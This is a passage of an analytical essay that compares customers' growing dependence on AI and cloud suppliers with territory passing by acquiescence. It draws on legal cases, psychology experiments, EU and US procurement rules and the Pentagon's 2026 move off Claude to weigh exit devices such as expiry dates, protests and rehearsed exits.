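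Each party in this example would stay silent even if it knew that the other nineteen would too, so none is relying on another to object. This is therefore not free riding, though people often call it that. Free riding requires a larger loss. If each party stood to lose 4, each would gain by objecting alone, but would gain more if somebody else did it. Suppose they can't coordinate, and each objects with the probability that makes objecting and waiting equally attractive to the others. That probability is about 1.5%, so the chance that nobody objects is about 74%, even though every one of the twenty would then have been better off objecting than letting the series run.

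An objection is more likely when the loss is divided unequally. A party that bears more than 7.5% of the original loss of 40 will object alone, because it would lose more than 3. A big hospital group might therefore challenge a supplier when a hundred small clinics would not, and the clinics would benefit from its objection. But the supplier can give the hospital group a discount and leave the clinics with the original terms.

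Johor did not have this problem, because the island belonged to Johor and no other state shared the loss. Many of the people harmed by dependence on AI, such as patients, have no contract with the supplier.

### Experiments on gradual change

In the arithmetic, organisations notice every step and decide whether to respond, but people may also fail to notice a slow change. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports the best-known experiments on this.

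In the first, 76 people, most of them students, looked at photographs of jars of pennies and approved or rejected estimates of the money inside. Each jar held about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14. The other group saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they also reached $14. From the eleventh round to the sixteenth, both groups judged the same jars and the same inflated estimates. The gradual group approved 52% of them and the abrupt group 24%.

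To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10%. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but faced a one-in-ten chance of a check that would cost them $5 if the estimate was badly wrong. Approving a badly wrong estimate of $14 therefore earned them 56 cents and carried an expected penalty of 50 cents, so they had little financial reason either to approve it or to refuse.

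In the second experiment, 74 participants judged estimates for twelve rounds. In the last two rounds, the gradual group approved 43% of the inflated estimates and the abrupt group 12%. Participants then estimated the money themselves and were paid for accuracy. The gradual group's average was $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23, so the slow rise had apparently changed what people believed was in the jar, though by far less than $4. But the abrupt group had also seen ten accurate estimates, which gave it more practice at recognising $10. The gradual group's results may therefore be partly due to less practice, rather than to people tolerating misconduct because it grows slowly.

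Bazerman no longer stands by the paper. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report the sources of their joint data, that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study and had not confirmed the original result. He also reported there that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies and that he never had the raw data. Other researchers had accused Gino of falsifying data in separate papers, which she denies. The 2009 figures are now weak support for any claim about AI, although one failed replication doesn't prove that the effect is absent.

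Related experiments tested people's own cheating. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, participants whose opportunities to cheat grew gradually cheated at twice the rate of the other groups. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) attributes such escalation to moral disengagement, in which people excuse conduct they would otherwise condemn. If that is right, the staff of a growing supplier might overstep their permission without seeing themselves as doing so, but this does not show that the customer would fail to notice.

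Research on climate change provides stronger evidence that the form of information matters. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, 2025) reports experiments with 799 people. Some saw continuous data, such as average temperatures, and others saw yes-or-no data, such as whether a lake had frozen each winter. The underlying trends were equivalent, but people who saw the yes-or-no data judged the impact of climate change to be 0.40 standard deviations greater (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). Follow-up experiments with 398 people suggested that such data create an illusion of a sudden shift.

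A hospital could use the same idea by recording each month whether it could have managed for a week without its AI supplier. A change from "yes" to "no" would probably attract more attention than a rise from 61% to 63% in the share of work the supplier does. But Liu and colleagues measured only how serious people thought a change was, so their experiments don't show whether people would act on it, for example by cancelling a contract.

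### From individuals to institutions

A ministry should be better at noticing slow change than a student in a laboratory, because it keeps records, employs auditors, and can compare this year's contract with the first one. If failing to notice were the only problem, good record-keeping could solve much of it.

However, institutions have weaknesses that individuals don't. The official who signed the first contract may have left by the third, and a successor will tend to treat the inherited arrangement as normal. A single institution can also fail to object for the same reason as the twenty parties in the example. If a supplier takes over a little of each department's work, no head of department loses enough to justify a dispute, even though the ministry as a whole would gain from one.

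The institutions described earlier mostly did not fail in the way the penny experiments suggest. Britain's competition authority knew about Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI and decided not to investigate. Cameroon, which complained piecemeal about Lake Chad, came closer to failing to add up the steps. A few cases can't show how common either problem is; that would take a study of many organisations, comparing what their staff knew at each step with what they did about it.

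### Silence as approval

Customers usually buy a service because it is worth having, but in the arithmetic so far every step is a loss. If each step instead brings a loss of 2 and a benefit of 3, the organisation gains 20 over 20 steps. It would have accepted that total at the start, so neither psychology nor the burden of objecting is needed to explain its silence.

In many cases, people probably don't object because they are satisfied. Ukraine's army used Starlink because it worked, and hospitals use planning software because it helps them discharge patients. People who let a programming agent run without approving each action may also do so because it works well. If we treated every quiet customer as a victim, the theory would be impossible to refute, since satisfaction and helplessness would both count as evidence for it.

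Asking customers whether they are happy with the current arrangement won't settle whether they approve of it, because people who can't leave have a reason to tell themselves that they do. A better test would offer the same final arrangement to two similar groups of organisations, all at once to one group and in stages to the other. Similar acceptance rates would make approval the simpler explanation, while a much higher rate in the staged group would suggest that the stages made a difference. Some of that difference might come from what the staged group learned by trying the service, so the researchers would also have to check whether its members understood the full arrangement and could still leave.

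Another test is to make objecting easier. Customers who are silent because they approve should go on as before, while those who are silent because objecting is difficult should start to complain, renegotiate or leave. The EU's Data Act is due to abolish most charges for switching cloud providers in January 2027, so researchers will be able to see whether more customers switch. An increase would show that the charges had been holding some customers back. If little changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because other obstacles to switching would remain.

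## Does the analogy hold? The argument premise by premise

Whether a customer's silence resembles Johor's depends on an argument with four premises:

1. A limited right over territory can become sovereignty without a formal instrument.
2. An AI actor's influence can grow out of permitted access in the same way.
3. Silence by those who could refuse has a comparable effect.
4. The change therefore gets past the usual decision points.

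Only the first premise is true as a claim about legal rights, and it needs narrowing. The premises hold for some customers as claims about practical control, but most of the evidence for this comes from contracts and outages, and very little from the law of territory.

### Can a limited right become sovereignty?

Pedra Branca is the best evidence that sovereignty can pass by acquiescence, but the International Court of Justice never decided whether the rulers of Johor had ceded land in 1844 or only permitted a lighthouse. The judgment is therefore not evidence that permission can turn into sovereignty. Running the lighthouse also did not help Singapore's case.

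A defender of the premise can drop the word "become". Title still passed from Johor to Singapore without a formal instrument, whatever right the British started with. On this version, a permission may explain why the British were on the island, but sovereignty came from acts that went beyond that permission and from the owner's failure to respond to them.

That is harder to apply to AI, because a supplier can become indispensable without ever doing anything its customer hasn't allowed.

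### Can a supplier's influence grow in the same way?

Under Crawford's rule, no amount of activity carried out with the owner's consent can establish sovereignty. A supplier has that consent through its contract, so running a ministry's database, even for a century, would bring it no closer to owning the database.

The US Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a commercial right in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). After Iranians took American diplomats hostage in 1979, the US government froze Iran's assets. It then issued a licence, revocable at any time, that allowed American firms to ask courts to set some of those assets aside for their claims. Dames & Moore, which said Iran owed it about $3.4 million for work on a planned nuclear power plant, obtained such an order. In January 1981 the president cancelled these orders as part of the deal that freed the hostages. The Court held that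 the firm's interest had been revocable from the start, so the government had not taken the firm's property by cancelling the order.

Most AI suppliers are also private companies, whose acts create no title unless a state has authorised them. Kohen and Hébié quote the tribunal in a boundary dispute between Dubai and Sharjah, which held that control of territory depends on public authorities "or individuals acting on their behalf". The East India Company had public powers when it governed Bengal, and even then its gains went to the Crown. A cloud company has no such powers. If its home government granted them, it would still be working abroad with the customer's consent, and Crawford's rule would apply again.

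The supplier can gain slightly more under contract law. In many legal systems, a customer that ignores a breach for years may lose the right to complain about it. If a supplier trains its own models on a hospital's records in breach of their contract, and the hospital knows and does nothing, a judge might find that the hospital had waived the prohibition. This is close to acquiescence, but the supplier is freed from only one clause, and the patients keep whatever rights they have under data protection law.

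So the premise is false of title but can still be true of practical control, since a customer can lose its staff and skills while keeping all its rights. Permission protects the owner's title, because the guest cannot claim to act as sovereign. But it also weakens the owner's practical control, because it lets the supplier in and a customer that is sure of its rights may see less need to keep people who could do the work. The US government could revoke its licence effectively because the banks holding Iran's money would obey, whereas a ministry that revokes its supplier's access needs somebody else who can pay pensions the next morning.

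However, reading the premise this way weakens the comparison with territory. Sovereignty passes under a rule, and Kohen and Hébié note that a court applying the rule normally declares a legal position that already exists. No rule transfers practical control, and no one has to declare it, so a judgment about an island can't be evidence that a supplier controls a database. Practical control is also easier to lose than title. Singapore would still own Pedra Branca if it left the lighthouse dark for a year, but a supplier can lose control as soon as the customer has a working substitute. Control is easier to gain, too, because a supplier can have it even if nobody could prove it, while Singapore needed very clear proof of its title.

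The evidence that permitted access can grow into influence comes from cases such as NHS England's data platform and Starlink in Ukraine, but neither supplier came close to running its customer's organisation.

### Does silence have a comparable effect?

Mexico kept its claim to the Chamizal largely by sending letters of protest. A ministry could send its AI supplier such letters every month and achieve nothing if it kept using the system and had no alternative. Judges in territorial disputes treat an owner's silence as evidence that the owner agreed, whereas a customer's silence matters because it leaves the supplier free to continue, whether or not the customer agrees.

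It is also unclear whose silence should count. A hospital scan, unlike Pedra Branca, has no single owner. The patient has rights over the information, the hospital keeps the record, a software firm owns the program that reads it, and a cloud company owns the machine that stores it. Each can refuse part of the arrangement, but perhaps none can refuse all of it. If the hospital doesn't object, that doesn't mean the patient has consented.

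Having many owners makes silence more likely, as with the twenty parties who each lost too little to object, so control can pass more easily where ownership is divided. But a defence of the premise on these grounds would rely on how hard people find it to act together rather than on acquiescence, which requires an owner who knew and should have spoken.

The legal cases also took much longer. Sovereignty over Pedra Branca passed within 136 years of the first permission, or 27 years of Johor's letter, whereas NHS England went from a £1 contract with Palantir to a national platform in less than four years. The law's slowness protects owners because it gives them time to find out what is happening. In the Gulf of Maine case, about five years of American silence was too short to count as consent, but a customer could become dependent on a supplier in much less time. A long delay isn't always necessary,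 though. The judges in the Temple case held that Siam had accepted the map within about a year.

Two other bodies of law resemble the AI case more closely in these respects. In American constitutional law, the party that could object is a large assembly that finds it hard to act. In European copyright law, silence has legal effect immediately.

### Congress's silence and the president's power

The United States Constitution divides power between Congress and the president, often in vague terms. When presidents repeatedly do something and Congress doesn't object, government lawyers may later cite the practice as evidence that it is lawful.

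In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over steel mills to prevent a strike. The US Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In a concurring opinion, Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that past practice can support a president's claim to a power only if the practice is systematic and unbroken, and Congress has long known about it without questioning it. Judges may then treat the practice as a "gloss" on the president's powers, which helps to interpret the Constitution's words but cannot replace them.

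Frankfurter noted that presidents had temporarily withdrawn public land from private claims 252 times over 80 years, a practice the Court upheld in 1915. He found only three seizures comparable to Truman's, all from the second half of 1941. In 1947, Congress had also considered giving presidents such a power and had refused. Frankfurter wrote that "the accretion of dangerous power does not come in a day," and on his test three examples were far too few to make such seizures lawful.

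The US Supreme Court required less in *Dames & Moore*. Besides cancelling the court orders, the president had suspended American firms' claims against Iran and sent them to an international tribunal, though no statute specifically authorised him to do so. The court accepted that past practice "does not, by itself, create power", but held that it can raise a presumption that Congress consented. Presidents had made at least ten such settlements since 1952, and in 1949 Congress had set up a commission to distribute the proceeds. The court also considered it significant that Congress had held hearings on the Iranian deal and passed nothing against it.

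The law of 1949 is good evidence of consent, because members of Congress had to vote for it. Their failure to pass a resolution in 1981 is much weaker evidence, for reasons given in *Historical Gloss and the Separation of Powers* (Bradley and Morrison, 2012). Lawyers sometimes treat Congress's silence as agreement that a practice is lawful, and sometimes as a waiver, which Bradley and Morrison liken to the rule that lets a squatter gain land. Either way, the lawyers assume that Congress would object if it disapproved.

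But to overrule a president, Congress needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or enough votes in both to override a veto. Each member bears the burden of a fight but shares the benefit with all the others, much like the small clinics facing a common supplier. Members also tend to be more loyal to their party than to Congress. The executive branch has an office of lawyers who watch for encroachments by Congress, and Congress has no equivalent.

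Bradley and Morrison accept that silence can be evidence of consent, but they want judges to be more cautious about inferring consent from inaction. They also want judges to look for objections that fell short of a statute, and to trust a practice more if both parties have followed it over a long period. An auditor could follow the same advice when asking whether a ministry really approved of its supplier's growing role. A renewed contract would be weak evidence of approval if nobody had time to consider an alternative.

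One answer is that Congress can always pass a law to take its power back, just as a customer can always cancel. *Congress and the Challenges of Historical Gloss* (2025) objects that statutes are hard to enact and that even a minority can obstruct them. Justice Robert Jackson, who also concurred in the steel case, thought judges could do little to preserve Congress's power, since only Congress could stop it "from slipping through its fingers".

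In two 2026 rulings, however, the judges were less deferential. In February they held that the emergency-powers statute at issue in the Iranian case does not let a president impose tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). The majority reasoned that Congress would have granted such an extraordinary power "expressly", as quoted in the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Learning Resources v. Trump and Trump v. V.O.S. Selections*.

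Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court voted 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* to overrule a 1935 precedent that let Congress protect some agency heads from dismissal. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) says Congress had created many agencies on the assumption that they would have some independence. *Slaughter* was not mainly about acquiescence, but it shows that an arrangement can last 91 years and still not be secure. By contrast, the International Court of Justice settled sovereignty over Pedra Branca when it ruled that the island belonged to Singapore.

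A hospital or a ministry resembles Congress more than Johor, because Congress has many members and must keep working with the branch it might oppose. But presidents hold public powers of their own, which suppliers do not. Presidents also usually have to obey the courts, while a customer that wins its case against an indispensable supplier still needs a replacement.

### When silence counts from the first day

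EU legislators decided in advance what silence means for one kind of copying. A 2019 directive allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, on works that the user can lawfully access. Rightsholders can prevent this only if they have "expressly reserved" their rights "in an appropriate manner", as Gauci quotes the directive in *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code*. A publisher that does nothing has therefore allowed the copying, whether or not it knew about it. Nobody has to show that the publisher consented or wait for any period to pass.

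Publishers that do object must use the right form, and courts disagree about what that is. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* compares two rulings, neither of which concerned AI training. In 2024 an Amsterdam court required a reservation of rights that automated systems can detect and process, but not a particular technical standard. In October 2025 a Danish court accepted a prohibition written into a policy on a public web page.

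In December 2025 an appeal court in Hamburg ruled on the photographer Robert Kneschke's suit against LAION, a German non-profit that had copied one of his pictures while building a dataset for AI training. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) describes this as the first ruling to examine in substance what "machine-readable" means for AI. The judges held that reserving rights in ordinary language was not enough to prevent copying in 2021, although the lower court had leaned the other way, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*. They also accepted that LAION was doing scientific research, which rightsholders cannot block by reserving their rights, as heise online's *AI Training* explains.

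The ruling covered copying the picture for the dataset. Nägele, Henn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* that both Hamburg courts left open how the law treats the later training of models. The case is now pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.*

Under the Hamburg court's approach, an owner who objects in plain German or English can still end up in the same position as one who said nothing. States can object more easily, since one clear sentence in a diplomatic note is enough. But a program that copies millions of pages could not be expected, at least in 2021, to interpret every website's terms as a lawyer would. That argument has weakened as AI has become better at reading.

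The EU's highest court is considering its first case on generative AI, brought against Google by Like Company, a Hungarian web publisher. In an opinion on 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, called the questions about training hypothetical because there was no evidence that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He added that the text and data mining exception generally permits such training.

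He took a stricter view of answers that Google's Gemini chatbot bases on articles it has just retrieved. In his view, whether these answers infringe the publisher's rights depends on whether the chatbot got round a barrier such as a paywall and whether it reuses an article's form of expression so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) also treats implied consent to this use as a separate question from the mining exception. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have not yet ruled.

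In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) asks whether the weaker side in such a relationship can effectively refuse. He argues that the opinion assumes publishers can bargain with Google, though no competition authority has found that they can. A publisher that relies on Google for its readers may have a valid right to refuse but be afraid to use it.

The mining rule resembles AI supply in its speed and in the number of owners involved. But the publisher loses much less by staying silent than Johor did. It keeps its copyright and can still reserve its rights against future copying, though it probably can't get its articles out of a model already trained on them.

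### Is there no decision point, or one that judges find afterwards?

With text and data mining, the EU's legislators decided in 2019 to let silence count as permission, so individual publishers did not have to make a choice for the copying to be lawful.

Judges in territorial disputes work in the opposite direction, looking back over many years for occasions on which the owner should have reacted, such as Siam's receipt of the map in 1908. The map could take effect without any action by Siam's ministers, so it would be misleading to call such occasions missed decision points. If the ministers had left the parcel unopened, the judges would probably still have held Siam to the map, because the ministers could have looked at it.

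So the judges identify an opportunity to object and give the failure to use it the same consequences as a decision. This lets a change bypass a real decision point, since a treaty ceding Pedra Branca would have required someone to agree on Johor's behalf. To compensate, the judges require open acts, an owner who could have known about them, and very clear proof.

A customer has none of these protections against losing practical control. Its supplier can become indispensable through unannounced changes, and no judge has to find that the customer could have noticed them. But customers have many more occasions to decide than Johor had, including purchases, budgets and contract renewals. NHS England made several decisions about Palantir, and Britain's competition authority spent 15 months examining Microsoft's influence over OpenAI.

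The claim that control bypasses the usual decision points is therefore false as a general rule. The narrower claim that nobody has to decide whether all the steps together are acceptable is more plausible.

If such a customer later finds that it can't leave, investigators will probably find an old email that someone should have answered differently. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but it doesn't prevent the loss. Hindsight also makes the choice look more obvious than it was, as it does with Johor's 1953 letter.

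### A port in three versions

An invented example separates the legal questions from the practical ones. A public authority runs a port that handles 60 ships a week. Ten planners decide which ship gets which berth, crane and pilot. In the first year, the authority buys an AI system that proposes a schedule for them to approve. By the third year, the planners approve almost everything it proposes, so the authority lets the system issue the schedule itself. Planners then leave one at a time, and the authority doesn't replace most of them.

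In the fifth year, the supplier changes the system so that shipping lines buying its other software wait less for a berth. The authority orders it to undo the change, and the supplier refuses. The outcome depends on the authority's legal position and on how many ships it could handle without the supplier.

In the first version, the contract lets the authority leave on 90 days' notice and obliges the supplier to hand over the data. The authority also runs the port without the system for one week every year and has kept six planners to do this. In the second version, the contract terms are the same, but the authority has never tried to leave and has two planners left. In the third, a pilot project carried on after its trial period with invoices but no written terms, and the authority again has two planners left.

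| Version | Legal position | Ships a week without the supplier | Time to replace it | Can the authority enforce its order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, tested exit | Clear right to leave and to get the data | 48 | 4 months | Yes, at a tolerable cost |
| Contract, untested exit | The same | 15, though nobody knew this beforehand | 9 months | Only if the supplier gives way |
| No written terms | Probably a right to leave on reasonable notice; the data are in dispute | 15 | 9 months or more | Only if the supplier gives way |

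None of the three would lead a court to hold that the supplier owned the port or had acquired public authority over it. The supplier has acted throughout as a contractor, and the authority's silence could at most have affected the terms between them. Even if the supplier is foreign, the state's sovereignty over the harbour would come into question only if another state began to police the harbour or tax ships there in its own name, and the government failed to object.

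Once the authority has tested its exit, the supplier has access but not control, and it knows this. The authority can withstand losing a fifth of its traffic for four months, so it will probably never need to leave. But six planners who coped for a quiet week in February might not manage a month in the autumn, and the test result becomes less reliable each time the port changes.

A lawyer reading the contract couldn't tell whether the exit had been tested. But when the authority considers giving notice, it discovers that the port would lose three-quarters of its traffic for most of a year. For that period the supplier has practical control over who gets a berth. The authority could sue, and a judge might award damages or order the supplier to treat ships equally. The supplier might also back down to protect its reputation, but none of this would give the authority its eight planners back.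 The authority also couldn't say when it lost control, because it left each vacancy open for a separate reason and never considered them together. An untested exit may still work, so the lack of a test shows only that the authority doesn't know whether it would.

Without written terms, the authority has a harder legal case. A court would probably infer a contract from the invoices and the two sides' conduct, but the parties could argue for months about the notice period and who owns five years of scheduling data. They might also disagree about whether the supplier had ever promised to treat ships equally. The friendly letters of 1844 raised a similar problem, since the judges had to work out the terms from later conduct.

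In practice, though, the port without written terms starts from much the same position as the one with an untested contract, because each has two planners left. If the port without written terms had kept all ten of its planners, it would be safer than the port with a good contract and almost nobody who could schedule a ship.

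## How permissions can be kept from becoming permanent

Keeping spare planners, as one of the ports did, is an expensive way to stay in control. Territorial law gives owners cheaper protection, such as a clause in a lease, an expiry date or a letter of protest. Contracts for AI and cloud services can contain similar terms, some of which have been compulsory in Europe and the United States since 2025.

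### Reserving authority in writing

The lease of Guantánamo and the deed for Pulau Pisang recorded what the foreign user was allowed to do. A customer's contract can likewise state who owns the data, what the supplier may do with them, and that these terms change only if both sides sign.

English courts enforce contract clauses that allow changes only in writing. In *Rock Advertising v MWB* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that such a clause prevented a company from relying on a spoken agreement to reschedule its payments for office space. Many American courts, however, let the parties override these clauses by their later conduct.

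*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget, sets terms for most federal AI contracts put out to bid from 30 September 2025. The contracts must permanently bar suppliers from using an agency's non-public data to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. Silence therefore does not count as permission, whereas under the EU's rule on text and data mining it does. Contracts must also reduce the risk that changing suppliers becomes too expensive, for example by requiring the supplier to share its knowledge or hand over data and models in a form that others can use.

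The rules do less about gradual growth. Agencies need only consider requiring suppliers to notify them before adding new AI features, and a notice creates a decision point only if somebody can refuse. The rules also exclude national security systems, intelligence agencies, and common commercial products, such as word processors, that merely have some AI built in.

### Letting permission run out

A ministry that does nothing keeps its supplier if the contract renews automatically, but loses it on a known date if renewal needs a signature. Requiring a signature creates a decision point, but officials may come to sign without thinking.

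Renewal can become routine, as it has with American emergency powers. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Jimmy Carter declared one in November 1979 to freeze Iran's assets, and presidents have renewed it more than 40 times. The same law requires both houses of Congress to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, but for decades they mostly ignored this requirement.

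Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records in terrorism investigations, by contrast, did lapse. It expired unless Congress passed a new law, and Congress renewed it repeatedly from 2006 until March 2020, when the two houses and the president could not agree on terms. One difference is that presidents renew the emergency powers they use, while the FBI needed Congress and the president to renew section 215. Two examples prove little, but they suggest that the department using an AI system should not be the only one to approve its renewal.

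The American purchasing rules apply whenever an agency renews an older contract by exercising an option to extend it, so they cover existing suppliers too. Where practicable, agencies should also decide in advance what would make them stop using a system. OMB suggests watching for changes in cost, performance, the agency's needs and the supplier's demands, but does not mention dependence. A system that worked well and got cheaper would therefore pass every year, even if the last employees who could do the work without it had retired.

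An expiry date is also little help to a customer that has no alternative ready. NHS England, for example, extended Palantir's second contract because the new national system did not yet exist. If a supplier knows that its customer cannot let a contract lapse, it can use the expiry date to ask for more money.

### Objecting every year

Mexico's letters about the Chamizal stopped American possession from becoming title. A customer could send its supplier a dated notice each year listing anything the supplier does beyond the contract. This takes a lawyer a few hours and makes it harder for the supplier to argue that the customer waived its rights. It also leaves a record for the next official, which Johor's Acting State Secretary seems to have lacked in 1953.

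The main objection to this device, and to a lesser extent to the others, is that a protest can preserve a right for decades without preserving the means to use it. Mexico did not have to keep a city administration ready for El Paso, but a ministry that wants to leave its AI supplier needs staff who know the work, data that other software can read, and computers to run a replacement.

The letters may even do harm if they reassure people. An auditor who finds ten years of objections in the file could conclude that the ministry has the matter under control. A protest is useful to a customer that could leave, or whose complaint a court or regulator could act on in time, but for other customers it is mostly a record of what went wrong.

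### A date after which new facts do not count

In a territorial dispute, the critical date is usually the day the two states' positions clearly came into conflict. Judges disregard what a state does after that date, unless it is continuing what it did before and is not trying to improve its legal position. One case can have more than one critical date. The judges used a date in 1980 for Pedra Branca and one in 1993 for Middle Rocks and South Ledge, because the dispute over those two began later.

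Without a critical date, each side would have reason to rush to build something before the hearing. But judges choose the date afterwards, and acts before it still count. The critical date did not help Malaysia, because the Court found that Malaysia had already lost the island by then.

The Antarctic Treaty, in force since 1961, sets its cut-off in advance. Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom claim parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlap. According to Arctic Portal's *International Agreements*, the United States and Russia say they have a basis for claims of their own, and other countries recognise no claims. Article IV lets every party keep its position. Under the text in the United Nations treaty series (1961), "no acts or activities taking place while the present Treaty is in force" can support or defeat a claim, and no state may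 make a new claim or enlarge an existing one.

Under Article IV, claimants can also stay silent without weakening their claims. The United States has run a station at the South Pole, where several claims meet, since before the treaty, but running it while the treaty is in force brings the United States no closer to title. Article IV does not stop anyone from building stations, however, so a state can still expand its presence on land it does not own.

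A contract can include a similar freeze, under which nothing the supplier builds or learns gives it a right to renewal. That would settle the legal question, but the supplier would still have a practical advantage. Suppose a hospital's existing supplier bids £10 million for the next contract and a rival bids £9 million, but switching suppliers would cost the hospital £2 million. If the hospital counts the switching cost, the existing supplier wins. If it ignores that cost, as a strict freeze would require, the rival wins and the hospital pays £1 million more than it had to. That could be a fair price for keeping two suppliers in the market. A cheaper solution would be to fix the price of a handover in the first contract, when the hospital can still choose any supplier.

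### European rules on leaving a supplier

Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has barred cloud providers from demanding more than two months' notice from customers who want to switch. DLA Piper (2025) advises that this right to switch overrides any minimum contract period, even in contracts signed before that date. According to Deloitte Legal's *Cloud switching EU Data Act*, the move should usually take 30 days, or up to seven months in exceptional cases. Under the text published by Hannes Snellman, the contract must list the data the customer can take and allow at least 30 days to retrieve them. Kennedys' *From hitch to switch* notes that the coming ban on switching charges will have limited exceptions based on cost.

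Providers may still charge a proportionate penalty when a customer ends a fixed term early, so a hospital that accepted a discount for a seven-year contract may find it expensive to use its right. *The digital decade and its transformative impact on cloud* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says it is unclear whether the Act covers AI sold as a service. Some of the Act's provisions also do not apply to custom-built services, which are likely to be the hardest to replace.

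The Digital Operational Resilience Act goes further for banks. Since January 2025, it has required them to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical functions. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has also published a guide to cloud services. The ECB wants exit plans to be feasible and tested, according to a summary of the guide by the consultancy iason, but the ECB (2025) describes the guide as a set of good practices.

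Banks doubt that they can always leave a provider. The draft guide mentioned the difficulty of finding another provider "if an exit is required", and GBIC (2024), the joint committee of Germany's banking associations, asked the ECB to add "and possible" after those words. Arthur Cox's *A practitioner's guide to IT outsourcing* reports an analysis in which about 82% of critical or important outsourcing arrangements were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Of those, 95% were difficult or impossible to bring back in-house, so firms had no easy way out of about 78% of all critical or important arrangements. A bank can therefore write the exit strategy that the law requires and still be unable to leave the service without serious disruption.

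Banks' reliance on external providers was growing before the exit rules applied. The ECB found that the share of their administrative expenses going to these providers had risen from 6.8% to 7.2% by the end of 2023. That earlier rise does not show that the rules have failed, but there is no good evidence that they have worked either. Banks rarely publish the results of exit tests, and without them outsiders cannot tell how long a full exit would take or what it would cost.

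### How the Pentagon stopped using Claude

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is the best-documented case of a customer leaving an AI supplier. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 27 February 2026, he gave the department six months, until 27 August, to remove the company's products. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes how the deadline slipped to 2 September and then to 29 September as officials reissued the order. The Air Force did not issue its own version until 21 May. Contractors first had to find out whether software they had bought from other companies relied on Claude.

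In March, Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Some staff had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel. Others delayed switching because they expected the dispute to end, or because they would lose AI agents they had built. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, the military's platform for analysing intelligence and selecting targets.

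The work went faster than Saunders expected. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon confirmed in early October that it had stopped using Claude. Sources told the BBC that the military had still been using it for operations against Iran until then (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, citing the BBC). The exit took a little over seven months and ended more than five weeks after the first deadline.

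Nobody has published the total cost of replacing Claude, and most public statements about quality come from people with a stake in how the change is judged. Michael said that Maven's users liked ChatGPT much better than Claude. Shyam Sankar, technology chief at Palantir, a Pentagon contractor (Belfiore (2026), *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*), said the change had not hampered operations. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home equalled four hours on government systems, but said this was mainly because those systems lacked agents and other tools. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened without figures on errors before and after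 the change.

So even deep dependence on one AI model can be reversed, at least by a customer with the Pentagon's budget and several rival suppliers eager for the work. Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". But none of the devices borrowed from territorial law visibly helped the Pentagon switch. It switched because the defence secretary ordered it to, and a hospital manager has much less power over suppliers. The Pentagon also moved the work to other AI companies rather than taking it back itself.

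Some companies have taken work back from cloud providers. By October 2015, after about two and a half years, Dropbox had moved about 90% of its users' files from Amazon's cloud to its own machines, and it later told investors that it had saved about $75 million over two years. But storing files was Dropbox's main business, so it already employed the engineers it needed.

### Which devices are worth their cost

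Reviewing every small change is rarely worth the time. If a supplier makes 200 changes a year and a proper review takes five hours, the reviews take 1,000 hours, more than half of one person's working year. That person would probably approve nearly everything, as Claude Code's users do. The customer could save time by individually reviewing only the changes that give the supplier a new power, such as editing records it could previously only read. For everything else, the customer could check once a year how long it could manage without the supplier and how long replacing it would take.

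The only way to check properly whether leaving is possible is to rehearse it, which costs much more than writing a clause. Suppose a rehearsal costs £200,000 a year and being unable to leave when necessary would cost £10 million. The rehearsal pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by more than two percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible for a system that pays pensions, but not for one that drafts press releases.

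| Device | Worth its cost when | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Written reservation | Almost always, because drafting is cheap | The supplier's work no longer matches the contract, and nobody has amended it |
| Expiry date | The customer could manage a lapse or is preparing a replacement | The customer extends at the last minute because nothing else is ready |
| Renewal by positive decision | Someone who does not use the system can refuse | Officials renew without pricing an alternative |
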